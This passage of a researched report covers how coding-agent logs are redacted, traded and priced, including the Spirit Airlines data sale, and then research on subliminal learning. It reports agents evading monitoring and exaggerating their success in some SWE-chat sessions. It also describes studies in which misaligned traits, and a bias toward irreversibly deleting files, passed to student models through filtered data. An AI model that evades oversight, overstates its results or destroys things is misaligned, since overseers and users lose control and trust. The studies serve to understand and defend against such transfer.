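DataClaw has the most detailed redaction. It looks for the known formats of passwords and access keys, and flags long random-looking strings. It also replaces usernames with hashes, but this hides little because each dataset's name begins with the publisher's Hugging Face username. The developer warns that the process is "NOT foolproof" and can miss secrets in unusual formats and other people's details. For users of the Pi agent, Hugging Face recommends a separate tool that removes known secrets, has a language model review each session, and uploads only the sessions that pass.

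Trace Commons releases its data under CC-BY-4.0, according to _josh_meyer_'s *Donate your Claude Code traces to an open CC-BY-4.0 dataset*. This licence allows any use, including commercial training, as long as the user gives credit. The organisation objects that a few companies hold most of the data, but those companies can train on its collection too. Donors can't change the licence on other people's code. If a session quotes code under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who redistributes the code to keep the same terms, those terms still apply to the quoted part.

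DataClaw's consent steps depend on the user's honesty and patience, although they look strict. Its developer suggests pasting the instructions into a coding agent, which then runs the export and enters a statement that somebody has checked the exported sessions. The sample statement mentions a manual scan of 20 sessions. In TraceLab, a collection hosted by SyFI at the University of Washington, 52 users contributed 8,058 sessions, or about 155 each. If one of a user's 155 sessions contained a missed password, a random check of 20 would find it only 13% of the time.

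A second reviewer, like those at Trace Commons, can catch what the donor overlooked. But a reviewer from outside the donor's company may not recognise the code name of an unannounced product.

### Secrets that redaction misses

The security firm Truffle Security scanned about 815,000 public dataset repositories for working credentials, and the scan finished cleanly on about 670,000. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 such credentials in 6,003 datasets. Many came from public code and web pages that others had scraped in bulk, so the total is a poor measure of how many credentials coding sessions contain. It also undercounts secrets in general, because the firm included only credentials it had confirmed with the provider. A password to a company's internal database would probably not be counted.

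Two of the leaks came from chat logs. In one case, someone pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects software to the Ethereum blockchain, into a ChatGPT conversation that WildChat recorded. Other people built new datasets from WildChat, and the scan found the same working key in 1,131 datasets. In the other, someone gave a chatbot code that contained an Amazon cloud key tied to a Brazilian lending company. That conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, which others copied about 18 times.

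Deleting the original log doesn't remove the copies. The owner of a leaked key can cancel it, which makes the copied key useless, but a colleague's name or a trade secret stays exposed. Hugging Face scans public uploads and emails the uploader when it finds a working credential, but Ayrey says that many people don't act on the warning.

Published agent sessions can also leak secrets. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses from real user sessions posted online. These were in parts of the sessions that the people sharing them could not read. Since developers cannot check those parts for secrets, leaving them out is safer.

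Even a good filter will fail somewhere in a large enough collection. If it catches each secret with probability r, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n secrets gets through is

1 − rⁿ

If a filter catches 99% of secrets and its misses are independent, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one secret in a set of 100. Real misses are not independent, because a filter that doesn't recognise one company's key format will miss every key in that format.

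Redaction filters are also meant to remove only some kinds of sensitive information. *RedactionBench* (2026) tests redaction on 200 documents, including code, logs and terminal sessions, about half of them synthetic. For code, it requires a filter to remove only secrets and anything that would reveal a contributor's identity, because it assumes an administrator has already dealt with intellectual property. A filter could therefore get a perfect score while leaving an employer's entire program in the log.

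### What SWE-chat found

SWE-chat is the best measured of the public collections. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each agent session next to the code and links it to the resulting commit. Developers find Entire useful because it records which prompts produced which lines. The researchers use GitHub's search to find records that developers have pushed to public repositories, and they include repositories whose licences allow redistribution. As with ShareGPT, the contributors chose to make their logs public, mostly for their own purposes.

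The number of sessions in the collection more than tripled between April and September 2026, and the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707. The collection now has over 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to about 69%. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, so one company's habits have a large influence on the results. Baumann and colleagues also warn that early adopters working in public may not resemble other developers.

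The sample also over-represents successful sessions, because the log never reaches the repository if a user abandons an agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session out of 100, and the average was 73.2. If a tenth of all sessions had been abandoned and would have scored zero, the average for all sessions would be 65.9.

In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question on only about 3%. The agent's requests to begin work after finishing a plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users apparently read the plan, saw that it was wrong and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

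There are two ways to calculate how much of the agents' code survived:

coding efficiency = lines committed ÷ all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = lines committed ÷ lines left after the agent's own rewrites

If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 10 of them itself and the user deletes another 30, its efficiency is 60% (60 of 100 lines) and its survival rate is 67% (60 of the 90 lines it did not replace). The actual efficiency was 59.4% and the actual survival rate was 65.4%. Users deleted 29.8% of what the agents wrote, and when the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form. Efficiency was 44.3% in the April release. Agents may have improved since then, but the mix of projects and agents also changed.

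SWE-chat gives model trainers a reason to be cautious about using code survival as their only measure of quality. Where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote everything. Users also kept more of the agent's code in the first group, perhaps because they checked it less.

The agents also behaved badly in some of the logs. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%.

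The SWE-chat team redacted the logs using one program to find personal details in prompts and responses and another to find credentials. This protects only the team's copy, because the developer's original log is still on GitHub unless the developer removes it.

### Who pays, and how much

Arca, a Mac app, offers developers money for recordings of their coding sessions. The details here come from its advertisement, *Turn wasted vibe coding into income*, and there seems to be no independent account of the service. According to the advertisement, the user points the app at a private GitHub repository and works as usual while it records. The app then estimates the session's minimum value without uploading anything. If the user is satisfied with the estimate and uploads the session, Arca evaluates it more fully and makes an offer. Arca says it deletes the upload immediately if the user declines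 the offer, and that it pays weekly in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

A buyer can't judge a log without reading it, and once it has read the log, it has what it was going to pay for. Arca partly solves this by letting the seller get a rough estimate of the log's value locally before uploading it. The real offer still comes after the upload, so a seller who declines has to trust that the copy has been deleted.

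Arca so far accepts sessions with Claude Opus and Fable, and says it pays more to developers whose GitHub history shows serious engineering work. It therefore seems to value both the model's behaviour and the developer's skill. It does not publish its prices or name its buyers.

In an August job advertisement, *Code CLI Execution Trace Contributor* (2026), OpenTrain AI offers software engineers $3 for each verified trace. The first batch is 20 to 50 traces, which would bring in $60 to $150. Contributors must supply the exact version of the code they started from, the terminal output and evidence such as passing tests. Wu and colleagues needed much the same things to turn a session into a usable task, but usually could not find them. The advertisement does not show how many engineers accepted the offer.

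Three dollars a trace is little for an expert's work, though the expert may have been doing the work anyway. At the median cost in SWE-chat, it would roughly cover the model usage for 110 committed lines written almost entirely by an agent. Contractors helping to improve Claude Code earned $280 for a task of about an hour, according to IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. They wrote prompts on request and compared code from two models. An OpenTrain contributor would have to submit 94 traces to earn as much as a contractor did for one task.

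A fixed price per trace also rewards faked sessions. If one agent can play the developer while another does the coding, and together they use less than $3 of computing, the seller profits from a session in which no human corrected anything. This may be why OpenTrain screens its contributors and Arca advertises that it verifies sessions.

Buyers offer far more for whole codebases. AI Nexus Daily's *Would you license your old/dead codebase as AI training data for $10k?* (2026) reprints a post in which an employee of the broker HUD AI offers up to $10,000 to license a private codebase. Another broker, Pangea.ai, advertises in *Get Paid to License Your Code* $100 per million tokens of source code and $40 per million tokens of git history, the record of past changes. It claims $6 million in earnings over 60 days. At $40 per million, the roughly 620,000 tokens of new input in an average TraceLab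 session would be worth about $25, but no buyer has promised to pay that for a session, and much of the text is command output.

The clearest case of payment also involves a codebase. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Keelan Miskell netted about $25,000 for the code of a crypto startup that was closing down. The same article describes a confidential pilot in which Google offered to pay Android developers for the code behind their apps and archived projects. The price is not public. Google's email did not mention AI, but a page linked in it did.

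There is less evidence that individuals can earn much from their everyday data. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes an app whose users set their own price for records of their phone activity, and notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers for personal data struggled. CodeSpeak's *Donate AI Coding Sessions* asks developers to donate the same kind of files that Arca offers to buy.

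### Whether the developer can sell it

Suppose an engineer at a payroll company offers Arca a coding session from work. During the session, the agent read 300 lines of the company's code, a comment naming the colleague who wrote the tax module, and a settings file with a database password. The rest of the log is the engineer's instructions and Claude's replies.

The employer has the strongest objection. It normally owns the copyright in code that employees write for their jobs, and the employment contract probably requires them to keep that code confidential. Copyright is less certain for code written by an agent, and in 41% of SWE-chat sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. But a duty of confidentiality doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so the employer could still object. Redacting the code wouldn't solve the problem, because the buyer wants the code.

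Arca lists a private repository, a suitable coding setup and a digital wallet as requirements, but not ownership of the code, even though an employer's code is likely to be in a private repository. Trace Commons avoids most of this problem by accepting only public projects.

The colleague could object to the use of their name, at least under European data protection law, but might have to send separate objections to the engineer, Arca and every later buyer. The name is easy to remove, but a buyer who has also licensed the company's git history can still identify the colleague by looking up who wrote the tax module.

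The leaked password endangers the company and everyone whose pay records are in the database. The company can make it useless by changing it, but only if someone reports the leak, and an engineer who sold the session without permission has a good reason not to.

Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude's replies to train a competing model, so Anthropic could object if a buyer did this. The engineer's own instructions may not be entirely the engineer's to sell either, since an instruction such as "round every line before adding" describes how the company calculates its payroll.

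A developer who works alone on their own product is in a much better position. But HUD AI prefers codebases with several contributors and a long history, and a founder who sells one needs to have acquired the rights from everyone who wrote it. Google assured the developers in its pilot that they would keep "100%" of their IP, but this only helps those who owned the IP to begin with.

Employers can remove most of these objections by supplying the logs themselves. *RealClawBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, used sessions from employees of the organisation that ran the agent. The organisation authorised this use in advance through its procedures for employee data, which may not have involved asking each employee. People reviewed every case for privacy and rejected those they could not make safe without changing the meaning.

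## The Spirit Airlines data sale and the price of work records

In 2026, Google agreed to buy records from Spirit Airlines that are mostly messages between people, not interaction logs. Interaction logs rarely have public prices, but this sale went through a bankruptcy court, whose filings list the bids, the contents and the terms. The sale is therefore some of the best public evidence of what an AI company will pay for records of work.

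### The auction

Spirit, an American budget airline, stopped flying on 2 May 2026, and its lawyers began selling its remaining assets. Google opened the bidding for Spirit's internal data at $5 million, according to Air Data News. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, bid $7.5 million. On 14 August Google won with $10 million, and Mercor's bid became the backup.

Five days later, another data supplier, Micro1, offered $12.5 million. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s attempt to buy Spirit Airlines’ data might come unstuck* (2026) quotes a law professor, Nancy Rapoport, who expected the court to reject the offer because Micro1 could have bid in the auction. The court eventually approved Google's bid.

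The auction shows that Google thought the data was worth at least $10 million, but not how much more it would have paid, because it only had to outbid Mercor.

### What the archive contains

According to PPC Land (2026), the list of assets filed with the court in August includes 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, dating back to 2018, and 500 million records from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service. The list also includes about 20.6 million shared documents, 667,563 IT support tickets and 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines of code.

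The code repositories come with 43,170 pull requests, which are proposed changes with colleagues' comments on them. Of everything in the archive, these are the most like agent traces, because they record a piece of work, someone's objections to it and what happened next.

The messages are also more useful when combined with the airline's other records. Suppose a storm closes an airport. The Teams messages show staff arguing over which flights to save, the crew records show whom they reassigned, and the rebooking records show where the passengers ended up. A trainer could give an AI agent the same situation and compare its decisions with the staff's. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests a similar use, although Google has not named a product or model.

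Spirit excluded its customer profiles, loyalty scheme and 15.8 million customer service chat sessions from the sale. If a chatbot handled any of those sessions, the sale left out the only human-AI interaction logs mentioned in the August list. Broderick (2026) reports in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* that the deal includes frequent flyer information, but the August list marks all 50.2 million loyalty members as excluded.

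### The flight attendants' objection

The August contract required an outside contractor to de-identify the data (remove or change anything that could link a record to a particular person) before Google received it. Google had to approve or choose the contractor and pay for the work, and it promised not to intentionally re-identify anyone.

However, the contract defined its protections in terms of consumers. The Association of Flight Attendants objected that "its payload is disproportionately employee-facing". The list included payroll and tax records, as well as files on 175,658 employees going back to 1986. The union's president, Sara Nelson, said "We did not and do not consent" in a statement from its parent union, CWA (2026). Spirit still owed flight attendants for holiday and sick leave. The pilots' union separately argued that some safety records should stay confidential even with names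 removed.

Judge Sean Lane delayed the sale, and the objections had considerable effect. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, must also review the de-identified data. The union then withdrew its objection, provided the final order matched these terms. Ordinary emails and chats stayed in the sale.

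Protecting people conflicts with keeping the data useful. Under the August contract, the contractor was to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person or flight would still be linked afterwards. If the contractor replaces a flight attendant's name with a code, the same code has to appear in the emails, the roster and the training records. A trainer needs those links to reconstruct the storm, but they also let anyone who recognises the flight attendant in one record find the others, just as a hash links a user's chats. In *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*, experts told Law360 that the archive might be of limited use if the contractor removes too much.

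Google has taken a different view of de-identification elsewhere. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, points out that Google has resisted orders to share search data with rivals by arguing that such data is almost impossible to anonymise. Work emails differ from search queries, but they are no easier to anonymise.

Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The next day, EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reported that the court had not yet entered the written order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer. Neither company seems to have since announced that the transfer is complete.

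### From $10 million to a price per message

The simplest calculation divides the price by the number of messages:

$10,000,000 ÷ 600,000,000 = 1.7 cents

A second reported inventory puts the total at about 2.56 billion, which gives

$10,000,000 ÷ 2,560,000,000 = 0.4 cents

The archive and the bid are the same in both cases, so the fourfold difference in price per message comes entirely from how the messages are counted. The four largest categories on the August list, which include ticket transactions and rivals' fares, hold about 21.3 billion records. Dividing the bid by that total would give a price of about a twentieth of a cent per record.

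Both calculations also assume that Google paid only for the messages. If half the value was in the code and operational records, the first figure would fall to 0.8 cents. Google also pays an unknown amount for de-identification, which raises the figure.

Even a correct average price is a poor guide to the value of any one message. Many of the 500 million Teams records are presumably greetings, thanks and one-word replies. If only one message in a hundred is useful for training, Google is paying about $1.67 for each useful message and nothing for the rest. Wu and colleagues could turn roughly the same share of coding sessions into test tasks. Losing any single message, even a good one, would hardly change the value of the archive, which depends on how many messages there are and how they connect.

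A price per interaction log would have the same problem. A million chats might sell for $20,000, or 2 cents each, with most of the value in a few thousand long sessions where an expert corrected the model.

### Other prices

The August sale was unusually large. SimpleClosure, which winds up failed startups, licenses their code, emails and Slack messages to AI developers. index.vn, citing Forbes, reports that the firm handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and that each startup received between $10,000 and $100,000. Together, these deals therefore brought in less than Google's bid.

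Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*, found no reliable market average. Some reported figures are payments, while others are only offers or amounts that someone hoped to get.

| Records | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit's archive, Google | $10 million | Approved by the court; transfer unconfirmed |
| Spirit's archive, Mercor | $7.5 million | Losing bid |
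| Spirit's archive, Micro1 | $12.5 million | Late offer, not accepted |
| Failed startups' data, through SimpleClosure | $10,000 to $100,000 each | Nearly 100 completed deals, by the firm's own count |
| Failed startups' code, bought by Turing | Tens of thousands of dollars on average | Five to ten completed purchases, according to its chief executive |
| Failed companies' datasets, bought by Micro1 | Usually up to $2 million each | Micro1's description of its purchases |
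| Brokers' pitches reported by WIRED | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Offers |

The brokers' lowest pitches are well above SimpleClosure's highest prices. The companies in the pitches may have been larger, but a pitch is also an opening figure, and a broker who wants a deal has reason to make it sound attractive. Averaging the pitches with the completed sales would be a mistake.

The sales also transfer different rights. Spirit cannot sell the archive to anyone else, so Google is paying partly to keep it from competitors. SimpleClosure licenses data, and a seller who grants one licence can often grant another. A startup that licenses its data to three buyers for $50,000 each earns more than one that sells outright for $100,000, although its price per deal is lower.

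### Selling the same record more than once

A used aircraft can have only one owner at a time. A record of work can train several companies' models, and the second buyer's copy is as good as the first's. This changes how much a middleman can afford to bid. If it expects to sell the data to n laboratories at a price q each, and spends k on cleaning it, it can pay up to

n × q − k

A middleman that expects to sell Spirit's archive to four laboratories for $4 million each, after spending $2 million on cleaning, could pay up to $14 million for it, even if no single laboratory would pay half as much. One commentator quoted by PPC Land thought Mercor should have outbid Google for this reason and sold the data three to five times. Micro1 planned something similar, since its offer refers to passing the records to "named AI-laboratory customers".

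The price q will tend to fall as n rises, because laboratories will pay less for data that their competitors also have. Exclusivity is therefore valuable, but hard to promise for interaction logs. Spirit could contract not to sell its emails twice, but a developer who sells a coding session cannot promise that the model's provider or a reseller, which may also hold copies, won't sell them. A log should therefore sell for less than an equally useful record from a company's own servers.

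Repeated sale also makes it difficult to infer a log's value from one transaction, or from resellers' discounts.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Google bought Spirit's archive "as is". Spirit guaranteed that it owned the data and could sell it, but not that the data was accurate, complete or useful. Google had signed a confidentiality agreement with Spirit in June, so it may have inspected some of the material before bidding.

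A seller of logs may be unwilling to allow even that much inspection. The buyer then has to guess how good the logs are, which can drive out good sellers. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 paper on used cars.

Suppose half the batches sold as Claude sessions are genuine and worth $10,000 each to a laboratory, while the other half contain a weaker model's answers and are worth $2,000. A laboratory that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $6,000. If owners of genuine sessions want at least $8,000, because they have to redact them and risk annoying an employer, they will not sell, even though a laboratory would pay that much if it knew the sessions were genuine. Only the weaker batches remain, and once laboratories realise this, the price falls to $2,000.

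Sellers can reduce the problem by proving where the data came from. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* advertises "verified data provenance", saying that every dataset comes from a real company that went through a real dissolution. Spirit's buyers had stronger assurance because a court oversaw the sale. Neither assurance covers the quality of the records. An anonymous reseller can't offer either one, and Zhang and colleagues' audit suggests that the labels on its logs could be wrong. The laboratory could train a small model on a sample first, but a dishonest seller can choose a sample that is better than the rest of the data.

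### Costs to people outside the sale

Lucy Thomson, the court-appointed ombudsman for customer privacy, recommended approving the sale because the revised terms addressed the risks to Spirit's 97 million customers. EconoTimes notes that her review did not assess the risks to employees or third parties. An email about a colleague's illness might expose the sender, the recipient, the colleague and the colleague's family, not all of whom worked for Spirit.

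Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Suppose a laboratory values a coding session at $4, and selling it costs the developer $1 in time and lost privacy. They agree on $3 and both gain. If the log also does $6 of harm to a colleague whose private messages the agent read, the three of them are $3 worse off in total. The sale still goes ahead because the price does not include the colleague's loss.

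Such exposure can also make personal data cheaper. In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar showed that people have less reason to protect information that others' data already reveals, so they will sell their own for less. If three members of a team have sold their coding sessions, a buyer knows a good deal about how the fourth works. The fourth might then accept $3 for a session they would once have refused to sell for $20, so a low price does not prove that people care little about their privacy.

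Spirit's flight attendants got better terms because a union objected on behalf of all of them to a judge who could stop the sale. People who appear in someone else's chatbot conversation usually have no one to represent them in this way.

### How quickly a log goes out of date

A log loses value when a better model comes out, because fewer laboratories want to imitate the old model's answers. This may be why Arca accepts only sessions with Claude Opus and Fable. If a log's value halves every h months, then after t months it is worth

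V = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where V₀ is its original value. Nobody has published a reliable h. With an invented value of six months, a $3 log would be worth 75 cents after a year. Spirit's sale took 95 days from auction to approval, during which a batch of such logs would have lost about 30% of its value.

The model's answers are the first part of a log to go out of date. The user's request can remain useful as long as current models fail at it, and a correction that states a rule, such as how accountants want invoices rounded, may stay useful for years.

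New models should affect the value of Spirit's archive less because people wrote most of it. A buyer can also be fairly confident that no chatbot wrote the emails from before late 2022, since they predate ChatGPT. But those emails could still lose value if models become so good at office work that training on such examples no longer improves them much.

### Who receives the money

If the $10 million were divided equally among the 80,000 email accounts, each would get $125. The people who wrote the messages will receive nothing from the sale, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). Lenders will be paid first, and executives will get bonuses tied to the sale.

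This division seems to be typical. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), Jia, Oala and colleagues examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that gather and control other people's material, while documented royalties to its creators rounded to zero. The terms of many deals were secret. In one familiar example of a platform selling access to such material, Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year.

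Public deals are not a representative sample, since large companies are more likely to announce them, and a count of them would miss most small payments to individual developers. Secret terms could also hide some royalties. But the finding fits how people produce interaction logs. Users write prompts and corrections one at a time, while a provider or reseller ends up with millions of them, so a buyer would approach the provider or reseller.

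## Hidden traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Buyers can search logs for wrong answers, passwords and bad behaviour, but a student model trained on the logs may still acquire a trait of the teacher model from outputs unrelated to that trait. This is called subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated it with language models in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

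### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues instructed a copy of an ordinary model, such as GPT-4.1, to love owls. They asked this copy, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. The remaining answers looked like "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these answers, without the instruction about owls, and asked it about its favourite animal.

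The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). To check whether training on number lists alone could explain this, the researchers trained another student on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. That student gave the same answer 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the favourite was a tree, and when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

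Harmful traits spread in the same way. Scientific American reports that the researchers had a misaligned teacher write numbers and removed any with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on it became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. One student told a user who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", according to Live Science.

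Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. The traits usually didn't pass to a student based on a different model from the teacher. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

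### Why a shared starting point matters

The study includes a theorem about this for a teacher and student that start with identical weights. After the teacher is trained, the student takes one very small step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce an error, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Under the theorem, this step cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the trainer uses, and will normally move them closer.

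Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in symbols. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first step is proportional to

JᵀJΔ

To find out whether this step points towards the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

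A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The length is zero only if the teacher's training made no difference to the outputs the student copies.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a preference can pass through numbers. The model writes the number a + b, and b alone determines how much it likes owls. Training the teacher to like owls raises b by 2, so its numbers rise by 2. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match those numbers. Gradient descent raises a and b by 1 each, so the student gains half the teacher's added liking for owls. If the student were a different model that writes a − b, gradient descent would raise its numbers by 2 by raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1, so it would like owls less than before.

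The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied training over many steps, using small networks that read handwritten digits. A teacher learned to classify digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy three of the teacher's outputs that do not stand for any digit, yet it classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On average, the student's training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit classification (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would be directly towards it), but the cosine was positive 78% of the time. Removing this slight component from each step reduced accuracy to 10.1%, although the student still copied the three outputs as well as before.

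A shared start makes transfer likely, but later work found that it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose developers had released several versions, so they could vary one ingredient at a time. They trained thousands of students on number lists under many settings and counted those that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than any control student did.

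| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

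The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a matched control. The medians exclude students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the table's figures. There were exceptions, including a gain of 61.1 points between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

### Agents that learned to delete things

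Number lists are very different from the logs that people trade. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes a similar experiment with agent traces, which tested whether an agent could learn to delete things by training on traces that contain no deletions.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a file that contained exploit code. They then gave this teacher model safe tasks, like reading files and writing reports, and collected 400 short traces, most containing just a task and a brief plan naming the tool to use. A filter with 25 patterns, covering words such as "delete", "purge", "wipe" and "clean", removed any trace that matched a pattern or whose plan named a destructive tool. They ran this process three times with different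 random seeds, which left 64, 245 and 127 traces, and trained fresh copies of Llama on the remaining traces.

The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete something or instead archive it, flag it or make a backup. Across 1,500 trials, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untuned model. The agents only wrote plans in this test. In another, their tool calls took effect, and they had up to eight turns in which they could look up a file's details or the relevant policy before acting. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untuned model.

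Fine-tuning on short plans could cause some of this regardless of the teacher's habits. The researchers therefore trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

| Model | Destructive action first, plans only | Destructive action first, tools working | Episodes ending in destruction |
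|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched student | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task teacher's student reached 16.4% even though its teacher had no bias toward deletion, so the gap between 35.5% and 1.2% overstates the hidden trait. Dang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on short plans teaches an agent to act immediately, sometimes destructively. The fairest measure of what the deletion-biased teacher passed on comes from tests in which agents could investigate first. In those tests, both controls behaved much like untuned Llama, but the deletion-biased teacher's students still chose destruction 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched students.

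The result is also rough, since with plans only, the three seeds gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The researchers had another language model audit the surviving traces, and it flagged only a call to purge_records() that the filter had missed. Retraining without that trace raised the second student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing a destructive example should hardly make an agent more destructive, so much of the variation must be chance. But there is good evidence that the effect exists, because all three students were well above 1.2% and it appeared again in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

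It is less clear how the habit got past the filter. The student trained on the fewest traces, 64, was the most destructive, and the one trained on the most, 245, was the least. A strongly biased teacher proposes deletion on many tasks and the filter removes those traces, so the bias affects which tasks remain. If the student learns from that pattern, inspecting traces one at a time could not reveal the problem. However, a strongly biased teacher could produce both fewer surviving traces and a more destructive student without the student learning anything from the missing tasks. The larger models' filters also removed little, and the habit still transferred.

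When the prompt explicitly ruled out destruction, the students destroyed something only 0 to 3% of the time in nearly every configuration. A teacher trained to delete only after a trigger phrase did not pass on that condition, though that teacher's training had been weaker.

Most buyers of logs would train a different model from the one that wrote them, and evidence that traits pass between different models is thin. Qwen2.5-7B students trained on the Llama teacher's traces chose destruction first 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.2% for untuned Qwen. The three seeds gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student was much less destructive than the model it started from. Dang and colleagues report no format-matched control for Qwen. In Llama, that control raised the rate by 5.7 points, so the trait may account for only part of Qwen's 9.3-point increase. An earlier test of transfer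 between the two families found a larger effect, with students' preference for one particular shell command rising from 0 to 45%, but it used only 20 tasks.

### A single direction in the model's activations

A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changes them. For each prompt x, they compared the activations h with and without the instruction, then averaged the differences:

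v = average of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

The result, v, is a steering vector. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model behave as if it had received the instruction. Training a student on the teacher's number lists shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v.

To test whether this direction caused the transfer, they removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers but left the instruction in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Students did acquire it from numbers written by a model with v added and no instruction. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of its preference, so this single direction explains most of the effect but not all.

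This also explains why some traits fail to transfer. In Qwen, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not pick up those preferences either. Other models represent the same animal with a different direction, so the traces it leaves in one model's numbers do little to pass the preference on to another model.

Those traces are small. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than a neutral one did. When Kim and Choi banned 8 in that position, the teacher began to overuse 3 as the third digit. When they banned digits altogether, a snail-loving teacher sometimes wrote "snail", and when they banned that word, it wrote misspellings of it. The widest ban still cut what a student learned to about a quarter of what it learned without a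 ban. Changing the small part of the teacher's network that writes the trait into its output halved the transfer, but someone who buys logs has no access to the teacher.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect depends on the training method. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, to add to them:

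W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

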